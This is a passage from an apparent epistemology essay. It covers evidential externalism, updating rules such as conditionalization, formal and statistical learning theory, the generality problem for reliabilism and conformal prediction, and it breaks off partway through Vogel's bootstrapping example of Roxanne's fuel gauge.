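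An internalist could say that Nour has conscious evidence in her host's tone and expressions, but Srinivasan stipulates that Nour detects these cues without being conscious of them. Srinivasan also imagines a woman with exactly the same conscious experiences whose host is merely awkward, and judges that this woman's belief is unjustified. Internalists will probably not share that judgment. Goldman's idea of a mental list of good and bad processes offers another explanation of why Nour seems better placed than Norman, since most people are familiar with sensing hostility in someone's manner but few have experienced reliable clairvoyance.

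Another of Srinivasan's cases supports the distinction between justification and excuse. Radha lives in a community where everyone she trusts says a disobedient wife deserves to be beaten. She has thought hard about this and agrees, so she believes she deserves her husband's beatings. Srinivasan says Radha's belief is excused but not justified. Like the demon's victim, Radha has been systematically misled and reasons as well as she can.

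Srinivasan tests whether political sympathy is distorting our judgment in these cases by imagining Thomas, who grows up among people who all think abortion is permissible. In the story, abortion is wrong, and Thomas believes this because he is sensitive to that fact. Srinivasan disagrees with Thomas about abortion but still judges that he would be justified. This is some evidence that political sympathy is not distorting the judgments, though it is only one philosopher's report of her own reaction.

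Even if Srinivasan is right about all these people, an internalist may want something that neither a justification nor an excuse provides. On her way home, Nour might wonder whether to trust her conviction, and the woman with the awkward host might wonder the same about hers. Hearing that nobody will blame her would not help either of them decide. A record of how often such convictions have proved correct would help them both, as it would help Norman.

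## Updating rules for reasoners who cannot identify their evidence

Nour could use such a record to plan ahead. If her convictions of this kind had proved correct four times in five, she could decide to be 80% confident the next time she had one. A rule like this, which says in advance how confident to be after each thing one might learn, is an updating plan. The best-known updating plan is conditionalization, which philosophers, statisticians and economists all use. It tells a person who learns E to become as confident of any proposition *p* as she already was on the supposition that E is true:

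new confidence in *p* = (old confidence in *p* and E together) / (old confidence in E)

Someone who rolls a fair die without looking should be 1/6 confident that it shows a six. If she then learns only that the number is even, her confidence should rise to (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

### What the standard defences assume

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued that a person should expect conditionalization to leave her confidence more accurate than any other plan that depends only on what she learns. Confidence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for truths and to 0 for falsehoods. David Lewis defended conditionalization by arguing that anyone who plans to update in another way will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that could lose her money and could not win her any.

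Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that Greaves and Wallace's proof covers only some cases. It assumes that whatever the person learns is true, and that the things she might learn divide the possibilities into cells that do not overlap, such as odd and even numbers on a die. But Schoenfield sees nothing irrational in a person expecting, before she glances at the die, that she will learn either just that the number is even or that it is a six. These two propositions overlap, because a six makes both true.

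*Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) sets out an internalist reply. A person who learns only that the number is even can also notice that she has not become certain of a six. Her total evidence then includes this fact about her own mind, which rules out the case where she learned more, so the cells no longer overlap. The reply works in general only if people can always tell from their evidence what their evidence is. Externalists about evidence deny this, often for the same reasons that led Williamson to deny that people always know whether they feel cold.

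### The friend and the stranger

In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) describe someone waiting in a café for a friend she has not seen for a long time. The next person to come in is equally likely to be her friend or a stranger who looks similar. If it is her friend (the good case), she recognizes the face, and her evidence rules out the stranger. If it is the stranger (the bad case), she can't tell who it is, and her evidence rules out neither possibility.

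*Just As Planned* (Zendejas Medina 2023) gives an account of illusion that is common among externalists. A person opens her eyes and seems to see a hand. If the hand is real, she learns that she has a hand. If a demon is deceiving her, she learns only that she seems to see one, so she cannot tell from her evidence which case she is in.

We can compare plans for the café by their expected squared error. If the woman has confidence *c* that the case is good, her error is (1 − *c*)² in the good case and *c*² in the bad case, so lower scores are better. Assume for now that she carries out each plan exactly:

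- If she conditionalizes on her evidence, she becomes certain of the good case when it obtains and stays at 50% in the bad case. Her expected error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.
- If she conditionalizes on the fact that this is her evidence, she becomes certain of the bad case whenever it obtains, because only then does her evidence rule out nothing. She is certain of the truth in both cases, and her expected error is 0.
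- If she must have the same confidence in both cases, the best she can do is to stay at 50%, with an expected error of 0.25.

The plan with the perfect score requires her to be sure she is looking at a stranger when she can't tell whether she is.

When the bodies of evidence a person might receive can overlap, the standard arguments support a plan on which someone who learns E conditionalizes on the proposition that she learned E, rather than on E itself. Schoenfield proved that this plan has the highest expected accuracy among plans that depend only on what a person learns. She concludes only that ideally rational people update this way if rational updating is whatever maximizes expected accuracy. But if it is, anyone who learns something must also be certain that she has learned it, which externalists about evidence deny.

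Matthias Hild had reached the same rule in 1998 through an argument about Dutch books. Zendejas Medina reports that Hild showed it is the only plan of this kind that protects a person from them. Suppose that the woman in the café plans to conditionalize on her evidence, and that a bookmaker knows who is about to come in. He first offers her an even bet that wins her 20 cents in the bad case and loses her 20 cents in the good one. Only in the bad case, he then offers to sell her for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the newcomer is her friend. Both offers look fair to her when he makes them. In the good case she loses 20 cents. In the bad case she wins 20 cents but loses the 50 she paid for the ticket, for a total loss of 30 cents.

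It isn't clear that this loss shows she is irrational, since losing money to a better-informed opponent generally doesn't. The bookmaker wins because he knows which case she is in and she does not, and he would win just as much from someone who stayed at 50% in both cases. His bets also work only if she doesn't treat his second offer as a clue about which case she is in.

Nilanjan Das argued that a plan is immune to Dutch books if and only if it is both transparent and reflective, according to a summary from Oxford's Jowett Society (2018). Roughly, someone who complies with a transparent plan is certain what her evidence is, and someone who complies with a reflective plan can't set up an inquiry that she knows will make her more confident of something. Das showed that if externalists about evidence are right, planning to conditionalize can violate one or both of these conditions. Like Hild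 and Schoenfield, he evaluated plans, not people's imperfect attempts to follow them.

### Choosing what to become confident of

Reflectiveness matters even when no bookmaker is involved. In the café, a person who conditionalizes on her evidence ends up 100% confident of the good case half the time and 50% confident otherwise. Her average confidence is therefore 75%, although the good case occurs only half the time, and she can foresee this bias before anyone comes in.

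Gallow discusses a more alarming example from Bernhard Salow. A woman who would like to be popular is 1/3 confident that she is. A confidant who knows the truth hides a ball under the second of three cups if she is popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between the first and the third. Then he lifts an empty cup, either the first or the third. Suppose her total evidence is that the ball is not under the cup he lifted. Whichever cup that is, conditionalizing raises her confidence that the ball is under the second cup, and so that she is popular, to 1/2. If they repeat the procedure, her confidence rises to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, whether or not she is popular.

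The usual way to avoid this is to conditionalize on the fact that he showed her, say, the first cup. He would do this half the time if the ball were under the second cup and every time if it were under the third, so her confidence should be

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

which is where she started. But this solution requires her to take account of which evidence she received, and externalists say that her evidence may not tell her that. They could deny that anyone is ever in a situation like this one, but Gallow thinks that would strain credibility. He concludes that externalists should give up conditionalization.

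### Zendejas Medina's defence of conditionalization

Zendejas Medina accepts that the plan Hild and Schoenfield favour scores best, but denies that people must carry it out. In his example, a poker player decides that she should raise if the next card gives her the best hand. It does, but she can't see the other hands, and her opponents' behaviour suggests that one of them has a better hand. She is not required to raise, because she has not learned that her plan's condition holds. Similarly, the woman looking at the stranger has a plan for what to think if her evidence rules out nothing, but she has not learned that it rules out nothing.

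He then gives his own argument for conditionalization:

1. For any proposition E, the best plan for what to believe if E is true is to conditionalize on E.
2. A person who learns exactly E, and nothing more, should carry out the plan she previously thought best for E.
3. So a person who learns exactly E should conditionalize on E.

He supports the second step by imagining someone who decides that a raincoat would be better than an umbrella if it rains. The next morning she takes the umbrella and says she changed her mind when she learned it was raining. Her explanation makes no sense, because her plan was already for rain. In the café, the woman learns from the stranger's arrival only that the newcomer is either her friend or a stranger. The best plan for that condition is to stay at 50%, so that is the rational response.

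In this argument, Zendejas Medina evaluates a response by whether it fits the plan that the person preferred for what she has in fact learned. He acknowledges that she may not know which response fits, and says that externalists typically deny that norms of rationality must always guide people. He has therefore defended conditionalization as a criterion for evaluating responses, but the woman in the café still can't use it to decide how confident to be. His argument also doesn't remove the foreseeable bias that worries Gallow.

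There is also something unstable about a person who does exactly what he recommends. She is certain that the newcomer is her friend when it is, and 50% confident when it is a stranger. If she can respond differently in the two cases, it is hard to see what stops her from planning to drop to zero when the newcomer is a stranger. Isaacs and Russell consider a version of this suggestion, also from Salow, in which she notices that she does not feel sure and infers that the newcomer must be a stranger. They answer that her introspection may be no better than her eyesight, so when she can't tell whether it is her friend, she may also be unable to tell whether she feels sure. But if her mind is that unclear to her, we should also doubt that she will carry out conditionalization correctly.

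This may explain why Gallow, like Isaacs and Russell, connects uncertainty about one's evidence with the expectation of making mistakes. Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, says the connection seems puzzling at first but makes sense on reflection. Zendejas Medina would resist it, since he thinks ideally rational people can be uncertain of their evidence for the same reason they can be uncertain of anything else, which is that their evidence may not settle the question. He could add that being able to respond differently to a stranger does not give someone a reason to be certain that the person is a stranger.

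In 2025, Meehan and Zhang proposed another defence of conditionalization, in which they judge a rule by its total expected accuracy across all learning situations instead of in one at a time. They consider only rules with a property they call global evidential constancy, and prove that conditionalization does best among these, even when the total includes situations in which people can't identify their evidence. The name suggests that such a rule must respond to the same evidence in the same way everywhere. Schoenfield's rule doesn't, because it treats evidence that rules out nothing as proof of a stranger in the café, but as no reason to change one's mind where nobody could have learned anything. This favours conditionalization if we want a general account of what evidence supports. It matters less to a woman who wants to be as accurate as possible in this café, since a rule can have the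 best total without being best there.

### Judging attempts to follow a plan

Schoenfield's result concerns what happens when a person successfully follows a plan, whereas Isaacs and Russell evaluate what happens when she tries to follow it, much as Schoenfield did with Revere's lanterns. They let a person adopt any plan, even "be certain of every truth", and judge each plan by the beliefs she can expect to have if she adopts it.

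In their version of the café, she never mistakes her friend for a stranger. When a stranger comes in, she does what she planned for her friend half the time, without realizing it. Suppose she plans to have confidence *g* that the newcomer is her friend in the good case and confidence *b* in the bad case. There are three possibilities:

- Her friend comes in, and she ends up with confidence *g* (probability 1/2).
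- A stranger comes in, and she ends up with confidence *g* by mistake (probability 1/4).
- A stranger comes in, and she ends up with confidence *b* (probability 1/4).

Her expected error is therefore

½(1 − *g*)² + ¼*g*² + ¼*b*²

which is lowest when *g* is 2/3 and *b* is 0. Two-thirds of the occasions on which she ends up with confidence *g* involve her friend, and all the occasions on which she ends up with confidence *b* involve a stranger. The result does not depend on using squared error. Isaacs and Russell show that any strictly proper score, one on which people always expect their own current degrees of confidence to score best, recommends the same plan.

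| Plan | Confidence planned for friend, for stranger | Expected error if she follows it exactly | Expected error if she tries to follow it |
|---|:---:|---:|---:|
| Conditionalize on her evidence | 1, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Conditionalize on having that evidence | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Stay at 50% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Isaacs and Russell's plan | 0.67, 0 | 0.056 | 0.167 |

If she tries to conditionalize on her evidence, she does worse than if she ignored the newcomer's face, because a quarter of the time she ends up certain that a stranger is her friend. She can be sure of carrying out a plan exactly only if it treats the cases alike, and the best such plan has an expected error of 0.25. She does better with a plan that she knows she will sometimes carry out incorrectly. Isaacs and Russell admit it is weird that this plan requires her to be surer about a stranger, whom she often fails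 to recognize as one, than about a friend, whom she always recognizes.

The best plan depends on how often she makes mistakes. If she takes a stranger for her friend with probability *m*, the best value of *g* is 1/(1 + *m*). When *m* is 0, this is 100%, so she should follow Schoenfield's rule. At one mistake in ten, it is about 91%. When *m* is 1, she responds in the same way to both cases, as the demon's victim does, and the best value is 50%. If she then tried to conditionalize on her evidence, she would be certain of the good case every time, and her expected error would be 0.5.

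Gallow had already developed a rule for people who expect to make such mistakes. He imagines someone in a room with a screen and four buttons. She tries to press the button that matches the number on the screen, but her hands shake and she sometimes hits a neighbouring button without noticing. Each button changes her degrees of confidence, which are displayed outside the room, where she can't see them. Gallow's rule is that pressing a button should make her confidence in each number equal to the probability that the screen shows that number, given that she pressed that button. If she presses the right button 80% of the time and each neighbour 10% of the time, button 2 should make her 80% confident of 2 and 10% confident of each number next to it. If each button instead made her certain of its own number, every slip would make her certain of a falsehood.

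Gallow proved that no other plan open to such a person has higher expected accuracy. In the café, his rule gives the same confidences as Isaacs and Russell's, 2/3 and 0. It also prevents the trick with the cups, because a person who follows it never expects her confidence to rise on average. In the café, she is 2/3 confident three-quarters of the time and certain it is a stranger the rest of the time, so her average confidence is 1/2, where it began. For people who are certain to carry out their plans correctly, his rule reduces to Schoenfield's.

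Conditionalizing is sometimes the best plan even when mistakes are likely. Isaacs and Russell consider an unmarked clock whose hand has twelve possible positions. A person who glances at it is equally likely to take the hand to be in its true position, the one before it or the one after it. Since each position gives her different evidence, under Schoenfield's rule she should be certain of the true one. Her expected squared error, added up over the twelve positions, is 1.33 if she tries to follow that rule, 0.92 if she never looks, and 0.67 if she plans to divide her confidence equally among the true position and its two neighbours. The last plan is the best available, and it amounts to conditionalizing on what an externalist would call her evidence. Whether a person should plan to conditionalize therefore depends on the pattern of her mistakes, which differs between the clock and the café.

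Isaacs and Russell also proved when the traditional picture of evidence is right for people who make mistakes of this general kind. Planning to conditionalize on the true cell of a partition is best if and only if the person never mistakes a state in one cell for a state in another and her guess doesn't depend on which state within the cell is true. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, agrees that the traditional picture assumes this perfect sensitivity and that real agents lack it.

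### Whether this brings back an internal standard

An internalist might welcome this, because the best plan for the café effectively tells the woman to conditionalize on the proposition that she has taken the newcomer for her friend, and that looks like a fact about her own mind. Gallow, and Isaacs and Russell, set out to do without internal evidence, but they may seem to have reintroduced it under the name "guess".

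Isaacs and Russell answer that their model does not specify how confident she should be of what she has guessed, so it does not require her to be certain of it. The guess also does not have to be a real mental event. It may just be a device for calculating how her eventual confidence is likely to match up with who came in.

Isaacs and Russell also describe a case without any guesses. A man's brother is competing against one equally good musician for a prize. Applicants like the brother get into the Juilliard School about 90% of the time if they win and 10% if they lose. The man is so emotionally involved that, whatever he plans, he ends up certain that his brother will get in, certain that he won't, or 50% confident. If the brother wins, becoming certain that he will get in has an expected squared error of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for staying at 50%, so the man should let himself become certain.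 The logarithmic score, also common, gives an infinite penalty for being certain of a falsehood, so by that score he should stay at 50%. Gallow says that he has no advice for people who may end up with a confidence they did not plan for any situation. Isaacs and Russell can offer some, but it depends on how bad it is to be confidently wrong.

These replies show that the approach does not require people to always be able to identify their evidence. Isaacs and Russell compare choosing an updating plan to designing a robot out of parts with predictable faults. The designer has to know how the parts behave, but the design can be good even if the robot cannot detect its own faults.

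An internal standard does come back in a different place, however. The woman in the café is her own designer, and the error rates in her calculation are her own estimates. If she thinks that she takes half of all strangers for her friend, she will choose the plan with 2/3 and 0. Suppose that she actually takes all of them for her friend. Her real expected error is then

½ × (1/3)² + ½ × (2/3)² ≈ 0.278

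which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by staying at 50%. The plan was the best one by her own lights, but, as with the gauge, which plan is really best depends on an error rate that she may not know. She could find it out by asking newcomers their names and keeping count of her mistakes.

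## Learning methods that cannot tell when they have succeeded

The woman in the café can discover her mistakes because newcomers can tell her who they are. Some questions never allow a final check of that kind. A birdwatcher can never prove that all swans are white, because the next one could be black however many white ones she has seen. But given a modest assumption, a simple method is certain to lead her to the right answer.

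### Reaching the truth without a signal

A birdwatcher who wants to know whether all swans are white can say that they are until she sees a black one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) discusses the same rule using ravens. This assumes that if there are any black swans, she will eventually see one, provided she keeps looking. She is then right from the beginning if all swans are white, and right from her first black swan onward if they are not. A sceptic who believes only what her observations prove will never make a mistake, but if all swans are white, she will never answer the question.

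Formal learning theory, the study of such methods, grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly later developed it as a theory of scientific method. Its basic standard is identification in the limit. A method meets this standard if, for every sequence of observations that the background assumptions allow, anyone following it eventually reaches a point after which she always gives the right answer. William James said that "no bell tolls" when science has found the truth, and this standard likewise does not require her to know when she has reached that point.

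A black swan would settle the birdwatcher's question, but no observation could settle the question in a harder example from the encyclopedia. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. A record of 100 white swans and 50 black ones fits both hypotheses, because either group could be the exceptions. Someone who kept her first hypothesis until the evidence contradicted it would keep it forever. A better rule is to switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far fit the other hypothesis. The exceptions must run out eventually, after which the majority colour will pass 70% and stay there. But whichever hypothesis is true, someone following this rule will never know that she has seen the last exception.

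Kelly proved that a question allows a method like this if and only if each possible answer is equivalent to a list of claims joined by "or", each of which observation would eventually refute if it were false. The list may be infinite, as long as we can number its members. "All but finitely many swans are white" meets this condition because it means that at most one swan is black, or at most two, and so on. If "at most two" is false, a third black swan will eventually refute it.

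*Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2022) considers what happens without the assumption that no black swan stays hidden forever. The assumption is essential because a person who sees only white swans has the same observations whether all swans are white or a black one is always hidden from her, so any method that gives the right answer in one case gives the wrong answer in the other. Even with the assumption, no fixed number of observations guarantees the right answer, since the first black swan may appear later than any date we choose.

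This is the strongest case so far that an external standard can guide someone. The birdwatcher can follow the rule just by looking at swans, even though she cannot detect whether she has succeeded. She can also understand, before she has seen any swans, why the rule is better than the sceptic's if she wants an answer. The psychologists who used Goldberg's rule lacked this advantage, because nobody had reason to trust it until he had tested it.

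Wesley Salmon pointed out, however, that this guidance is weak in the short run. Suppose a contrarian insists through the first million white swans that there is a black one somewhere, and then adopts the ordinary rule. She too will reach the truth in every sequence. Learning theorists reply by adding the goal of changing one's mind as few times as possible. The ordinary rule never requires more than one change. The contrarian may need two, because she must eventually accept that all swans are white and may then see a black one. But this goal does not rule out suspending judgment for the first million swans. After a hundred white swans, the theory therefore gives a reason not to conclude that some swan is black, but it does not settle whether to conclude yet that all swans are white.

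For some other questions, no method can guarantee even eventual success. A fair coin could land heads every time, so no method is certain to find out whether a coin is fair. Lin (2024), in *Unified Inductive Logic*, proposes that we aim for the best guarantee each question permits. If we ask whether a coin is fair, a method can have as high a chance as we like of giving the right answer, given enough tosses. If we ask for the coin's exact bias, a method can only have a high chance of coming close, because there are more possible biases than finite sequences of tosses, so no method can include every bias among its answers. Lin traces the idea of aiming for the best available guarantee to Peirce and argues that it explains why statisticians and learning theorists use different standards.

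### How many examples are enough

Statistical learning theory studies probabilistic guarantees, and it often lets people calculate how much evidence they need. Suppose a mushroom picker has 1,000 rules for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, only one of which classifies every mushroom in her wood correctly. She picks mushrooms at random and asks an expert about each. She discards any rule that gets one wrong and adopts one of the remaining rules.

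Let *H* be her set of rules and |*H*| the number of rules in it. Let ε be the error rate she will tolerate on future mushrooms from the wood, and δ the chance she will accept of ending up with a worse rule than that. It is enough for her to have *m* examples, where

*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The proof is short:

1. A rule that is wrong about more than ε of the mushrooms has a chance of less than 1 − ε of being right about any one example, and so less than (1 − ε)ᵐ of being right about all *m*.
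2. There are fewer than |*H*| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is less than |*H*|(1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this chance is less than |*H*|e^(−ε*m*).
4. That quantity is no more than δ when *m* is at least as large as the formula requires.

If she wants an error rate of at most 5% and accepts a 1% chance of failure, she needs

(6.91 + 4.61) / 0.05 ≈ 230.3

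which means 231 mushrooms. With a million rules instead of a thousand, she would need only 369.

In up to 1% of samples, she will still get a rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time. That rule will fit all 231 mushrooms perfectly, just as the correct rule would, so she cannot tell from its record that it is bad. Her method works for at least 99% of samples, but that does not always justify 99% confidence in the rule she learned from her particular sample. If all 231 mushrooms happened to belong to one species, she should be much less confident that her rule would work on other species.

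Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, connect this kind of result with reliabilism. They think that to justify inductive methods we must find a way to assess how likely their conclusions are to be correct. A popular view is that we can justify a method of inference only by adjusting our methods and beliefs until they fit together, but they think the results of this process are fragile. They use results by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis that cover both finite and infinite sets of rules.

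Those results depend on how flexible a set of rules is. A set of rules "shatters" a group of examples if, however we label each example yes or no, some rule in the set fits all the labels. The set's VC dimension is the size of the largest group it can shatter. There are infinitely many rules of the form "a mushroom is edible if it weighs more than *w* grams", but their VC dimension is 1, because none of them can count the lighter of two mushrooms as edible and the heavier as poisonous. If the VC dimension is finite, we can calculate how many examples are enough to choose a rule almost as good as the best in the set. If it is infinite, some methods still approach the lowest possible error rate, but there is no general limit on how long this takes. Someone who uses such a method is in much the same position as the birdwatcher.

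The mushroom picker does not need to know how common any species is, because her guarantee holds whatever the proportions are. Goldman's neutral chooser did need to know how often her sensations came from real doorknobs, and she had no idea. But the mushroom picker still assumes that one of her rules is correct, that the expert is reliable, and that she has picked at random from the same wood where she will use her rule. A person who had set aside every belief about the world could not assume any of this.

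Those assumptions can fail without warning. *Reliable Reasoning* (Kelly and Mayo-Wilson 2008), a review of the book that Harman and Kulkarni summarize, discusses a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The rule may work well until the government introduces a laundry policy, which would remove the stains without reducing the risk of cancer.

### No free lunch

The assumption that the right rule is on the list is harder to avoid than it looks. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert took to show that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with someone who tries to predict on each of three mornings whether her oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Whatever method she uses to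 predict from earlier days, she will be right every time in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in the last. If all eight are equally likely, every method has an expected error rate of 50%.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to this last assumption. If every history is equally likely, past bowls carry no information about future ones, so unsurprisingly, learning from them doesn't help. Wolpert replied that anyone who favours an algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he has given no reason to treat all possibilities as equally likely, or to assign probabilities to them at all. They accept the weaker conclusion that no method using only data works well in every situation where some other method would.

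This is compatible with the mushroom picker's guarantee, which holds in any wood. Suppose three yes-or-no features of a bowl of oats, such as whether it is hot, determine whether it is tasty. There are then eight kinds of bowl and 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. Even if we exclude none of these rules, the formula requires only 204 bowls for an error rate of 5% and a failure chance of 1%. But someone who has eaten 204 bowls has probably tried all the common kinds. Her error rate is low because most future bowls will be of kinds she has tried. She can only guess about the others.

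With 20 features, there are about a million kinds of bowl, and she needs about 14.5 million examples, according to the formula, if she excludes no rules. To learn from a reasonable number of examples, she has to restrict the list of rules she considers. If she leaves out the correct rule, she may do badly however many bowls of oatmeal she eats.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that we should justify many learning methods relative to a model, which is the set of rules that a person gives the method along with the data. Cross-validation, for example, means testing candidates on data held back from training and choosing the one that does best, which is provably a better way to use a given model than choosing the one that does worst. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no model is absolutely justified, because for any set of rules there are situations in which none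 of them is good.

This seems the right lesson for reliabilists too. A proof that a method is reliable if the world is a certain way gives a person a good reason to use the method if she already thinks the world is that way, but it does not give her a reason to think so.

### Which process produced the belief

Even when every assumption holds, a figure such as 95% describes a method over many cases, and people usually want to know about a single case. The reasoner with the gauge has this problem on a day when the needle is stuck. Her method can be correctly described as reading the gauge, which gives the right answer on 90.5% of days, or as reading a stuck gauge, which gives the right answer half the time. If justification requires, say, 80% reliability, her belief is justified under the first description but not the second.

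The generality problem is that any particular event of forming a belief belongs to many types, and reliabilists have to say which type's reliability counts. Richard Feldman argued in 1985 that they face a dilemma, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* sets out. If the type is so narrow that it includes only this one belief, its reliability is 100% or 0%, and every true belief is justified. If the type is very broad, such as "using an instrument", it includes both careful and careless readings, so they are all justified or all unjustified.

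In 1998, Earl Conee and Feldman challenged reliabilists to find a solution that picks out types of belief-forming process by a principle rather than case by case, gives plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and stays true to the spirit of reliabilism. They examined the existing proposals and rejected them all. Philosophers have offered several answers since Feldman first raised the problem, but they disagree about which standard should pick out the type.

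Mark Heller thinks the right type of process depends partly on the context in which someone evaluates the belief. A mechanic discussing today's fault would probably have stuck gauges in mind, while an owner deciding whether to replace the gauge would consider its whole record. This fits the way people talk about reliability. But a reasoner who asks whether her belief is justified may get a yes in one conversation and a no in another.

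Juan Comesaña argues that every theory of justification needs an account of what it is to base a belief on something, and that this account also solves the generality problem. On his view, the relevant type of process is forming a certain belief on the basis of certain evidence. The reasoner bases her belief on the needle's position whether the gauge is working or stuck, so the figure is 90.5% either way. This gives the verdict internalists would want, but it makes the gauge's actual state today irrelevant.

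James Beebe starts with processes that solve the same kind of problem, in the same way, using the same mental equipment. He then divides them until no further division would change how often the beliefs are true. Whether the gauge is stuck makes a large difference, so his proposal seems to give a reliability of 50% on stuck days. In 2013, Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that the division cannot stop there, because we could also divide the stuck days by whether the needle happens to be right. That leaves only types with a reliability of 100% or 0%, which is one side of Feldman's dilemma. To avoid this, Beebe would have to restrict which differences count.

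Kelly Becker also favours narrow types. He includes every feature that helps to cause the belief but leaves out what the belief is about, so that the same type can produce other beliefs. His proposal still depends on where the process begins. The figure is 50% if the stuck needle is one of the causes, but 90.5% if only events inside the reasoner's head count.

The problem is serious for a theory of which beliefs are justified but matters less to someone choosing a policy, who doesn't need to find the one correct type. She can use the 90.5% figure until she hears from the mechanic, because the only differences that matter to her decision are those she can detect and has some information about.

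### A good average and a bad case

A method can also have a high overall success rate and still fail every time it matters. In *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, Adler (2005) imagines a factory in which one widget in every thousand is defective. Smith plays video games and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 99.9% of the time. Jones tests each widget carefully with a detector and is right 99.7% of the time. Smith's method is more reliable, but it misses every defective widget. Adler argues that Jones can know that a particular widget is sound and Smith cannot, so knowledge must require more than a high proportion of true beliefs.

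The separate error rates show what the manager is paying Jones for:

| | Right about sound widgets | Right about defective widgets | Right overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smith | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Jones | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Smith offers to bet that he is right whenever he and Jones disagree, and he would usually win, because defects are so rare that only about a quarter of the widgets Jones rejects are defective. But if shipping a defective widget costs more than three times as much as rejecting a sound one, the factory should still follow Jones. A reliabilist could say that Smith's method is unreliable because it fails for defective widgets. But the reliabilist would then have to explain why we should count defective and sound widgets separately, which raises the generality problem again.

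Statisticians have studied the same gap in conformal prediction, a technique developed by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues. It turns any method of prediction into one that gives a range of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Suppose a woman has checked a gauge marked in litres against a dipstick on 99 days. She lists the 99 errors from smallest to largest and finds that the ninetieth is 5 litres. From then on, she predicts that the true level is within 5 litres of the reading. If tomorrow is the same sort of day as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list. There is therefore a 90% chance that it will be among the smallest 90, and so within her range, even if she has no theory of how the gauge works.

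But the 90% is an average over different kinds of days. Suppose that four fifths of days are warm and the rest are cold. Her range might include the true level on every warm day and on only half of the cold ones:

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but on cold days her range includes the true level only about half the time. The guaranteed figure is also an average over the sets of 99 days she might have checked. In about 6% of those sets, she would choose a range that includes the true level on fewer than 85% of future days. Like the mushroom picker with an unlucky sample, she would have no sign that this had happened.

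She would prefer a 90% chance on every day, whatever the weather. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, showed in the early 2010s that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Temperature varies continuously, so she has probably never checked the gauge at exactly today's temperature. Her records are therefore consistent with a gauge that is wildly wrong at that temperature and accurate at every other. A method that guaranteed a 90% chance even in that case would usually have to give her an infinitely wide range.

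Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani asked in a 2021 paper whether a range like hers could have a 90% chance of including the true level within every group that makes up at least a fifth of days, however the group is defined. She could achieve this by widening her range until it includes the true level on 98% of days overall. Even if all the failures fell within one such group, they would make up at most a tenth of it. But her range would then be wider every day, and the paper shows that no method can do much better without more assumptions.

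She can more easily get the 90% guarantee for particular groups of days chosen in advance. She can keep separate lists of errors for warm and cold days, and use a wider range when it is cold. She needs at least nine past days in each group, because with fewer, the method can guarantee 90% only by allowing every answer. In 2023, Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Candès developed a method that gives the guarantee for several groups at once, even if they overlap, such as cold days and rainy days. Rohan Hore and Barber proposed giving more weight to past days that resemble the present one, which gives an approximate guarantee for days of roughly the same kind.

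To use any of these remedies, she has to observe the relevant feature before she predicts. She can treat cold days separately if she has a thermometer, but she can't do this for days when the needle is stuck, because she would have to check the tank to know which list to use, and then she would no longer need the gauge.

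## How far a reasoner can measure its own reliability

Even without opening the tank, she could look for an imperfect sign that the needle has stuck. Take the original yes-or-no gauge, which sticks on 10% of days and is right 95% of the time when sound and half the time when stuck. Suppose the reasoner taps the glass each morning and flags the day if the needle fails to tremble. This check flags 80% of stuck days and 5% of sound ones. Over 1,000 days, the results would be:

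| | Sound days | Stuck days | Readings right | Points from believing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Not flagged | 855 | 20 | 94% | 664 |
| Flagged | 45 | 80 | 66% | −44 |

If a true belief scores 1 point and a false one −3, believing has a positive expected score only when her confidence is above 75%. She should therefore believe the needle on unflagged days and suspend judgment on flagged ones, which raises her average score from 0.62 points a day to 0.664. Someone who could follow the soundness norm exactly would average 0.72, so the tap recovers a little under half of the points she loses by not seeing inside the gauge.

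It is natural to turn a reliability standard into advice this way, by estimating how reliable you are in each situation you can recognize and acting on the estimate. But the estimate is only as accurate as the error rates it is based on. If the check flagged 20% of sound days instead of 5%, the readings on flagged days would be right 81% of the time, and she should believe those too. A flagged day would look the same to her at either rate. To learn the check's error rates, she has to find out on which past days the needle was stuck, and any method she uses to find that out has an error rate of its own.

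### Roxanne's gauge

It would be convenient if she could learn how reliable the gauge is from its own readings. In 2000, Jonathan Vogel argued that reliabilism wrongly allows this. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out his example, in which a driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. She looks at it every day and reasons as follows:

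1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.
4. (After many days) The gauge has been right every time.
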